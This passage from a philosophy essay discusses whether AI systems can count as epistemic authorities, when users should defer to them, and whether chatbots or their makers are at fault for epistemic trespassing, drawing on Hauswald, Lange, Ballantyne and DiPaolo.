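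The philosopher Rico Hauswald is more willing to treat AI systems as authorities. Lange (2025) reports in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that, for Hauswald, an authority must be better placed than others to provide reliable knowledge. It doesn't need to have beliefs or intend to communicate them, so a program that detects tumours more accurately than doctors could qualify. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, objects that language models can't be authorities because they can't take responsibility or be held accountable.

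This disagreement is partly about words. Hauswald asks whether a source is reliable, whereas Ferrario and colleagues ask whether it understands. Ballantyne's definition of expertise doesn't settle the matter, because it requires answers to be reliable or responsible, and a machine's answers might be reliable without being responsible. A patient who wants to know whether to believe a scan mainly needs reliability. Understanding matters more when a case is unlike any the system has been tested on, because a doctor who knows why a method works is more likely to notice when it won't.

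Lange accepts that some systems are authorities but thinks users should weigh their answers together with other evidence, not simply adopt them. Users should hold back or reconsider if the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system, if the system shows bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable source disagrees, or if they have evidence that the system probably didn't consider. The validated domain is the closest equivalent to a human expert's field. For a program tested on chest X-rays, the domain is fairly clear. A general chatbot will answer questions on almost anything, and novices have the same difficulty judging whether a question is within its competence as they do with a human expert.

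Lange also observes that AI systems don't show the hesitation and self-doubt that can reveal a human expert's limits. This is only partly true of reasoning models, whose written reasoning often includes doubts that are missing from the final answer.

Ballantyne's account, which is about the believer's confidence, can be adapted to a system without a home field or credentials. Researchers can compare the system's stated confidence with its record in each field without settling whether it has beliefs. The adapted account also covers a program that works alone, deleting files or running experiments with no listener to mislead. But Ballantyne's advice is for people who can recognise that they have judged badly and think again, whereas a model may produce a sentence admitting its limits and then answer just as before.

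On DiPaolo's account, trespassers abuse their authority over people who can't check what they say. A chatbot's users are in this position, and may trust a fluent answer about medicine because the chatbot has helped them with other things. The account fits the chatbot itself badly, since a program can't plausibly neglect a duty, though the companies that build and sell it can. These companies have less excuse than Pauling, who may not have noticed where his competence ended, because they can measure a model's calibration in medicine before they offer it to patients.

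For that reason, DiPaolo's account seems the better guide to who is at fault when an AI system misleads people, and Ballantyne's seems the better guide to what its makers should measure. A notice under every answer saying that a chatbot can make mistakes doesn't fulfill the duty because, like a famous scientist's "I'm no expert", it gives users no idea which answers to doubt. The makers of the model in the earlier example would need to tell users that its answers about drug interactions are right 53% of the time, or have it decline such questions.
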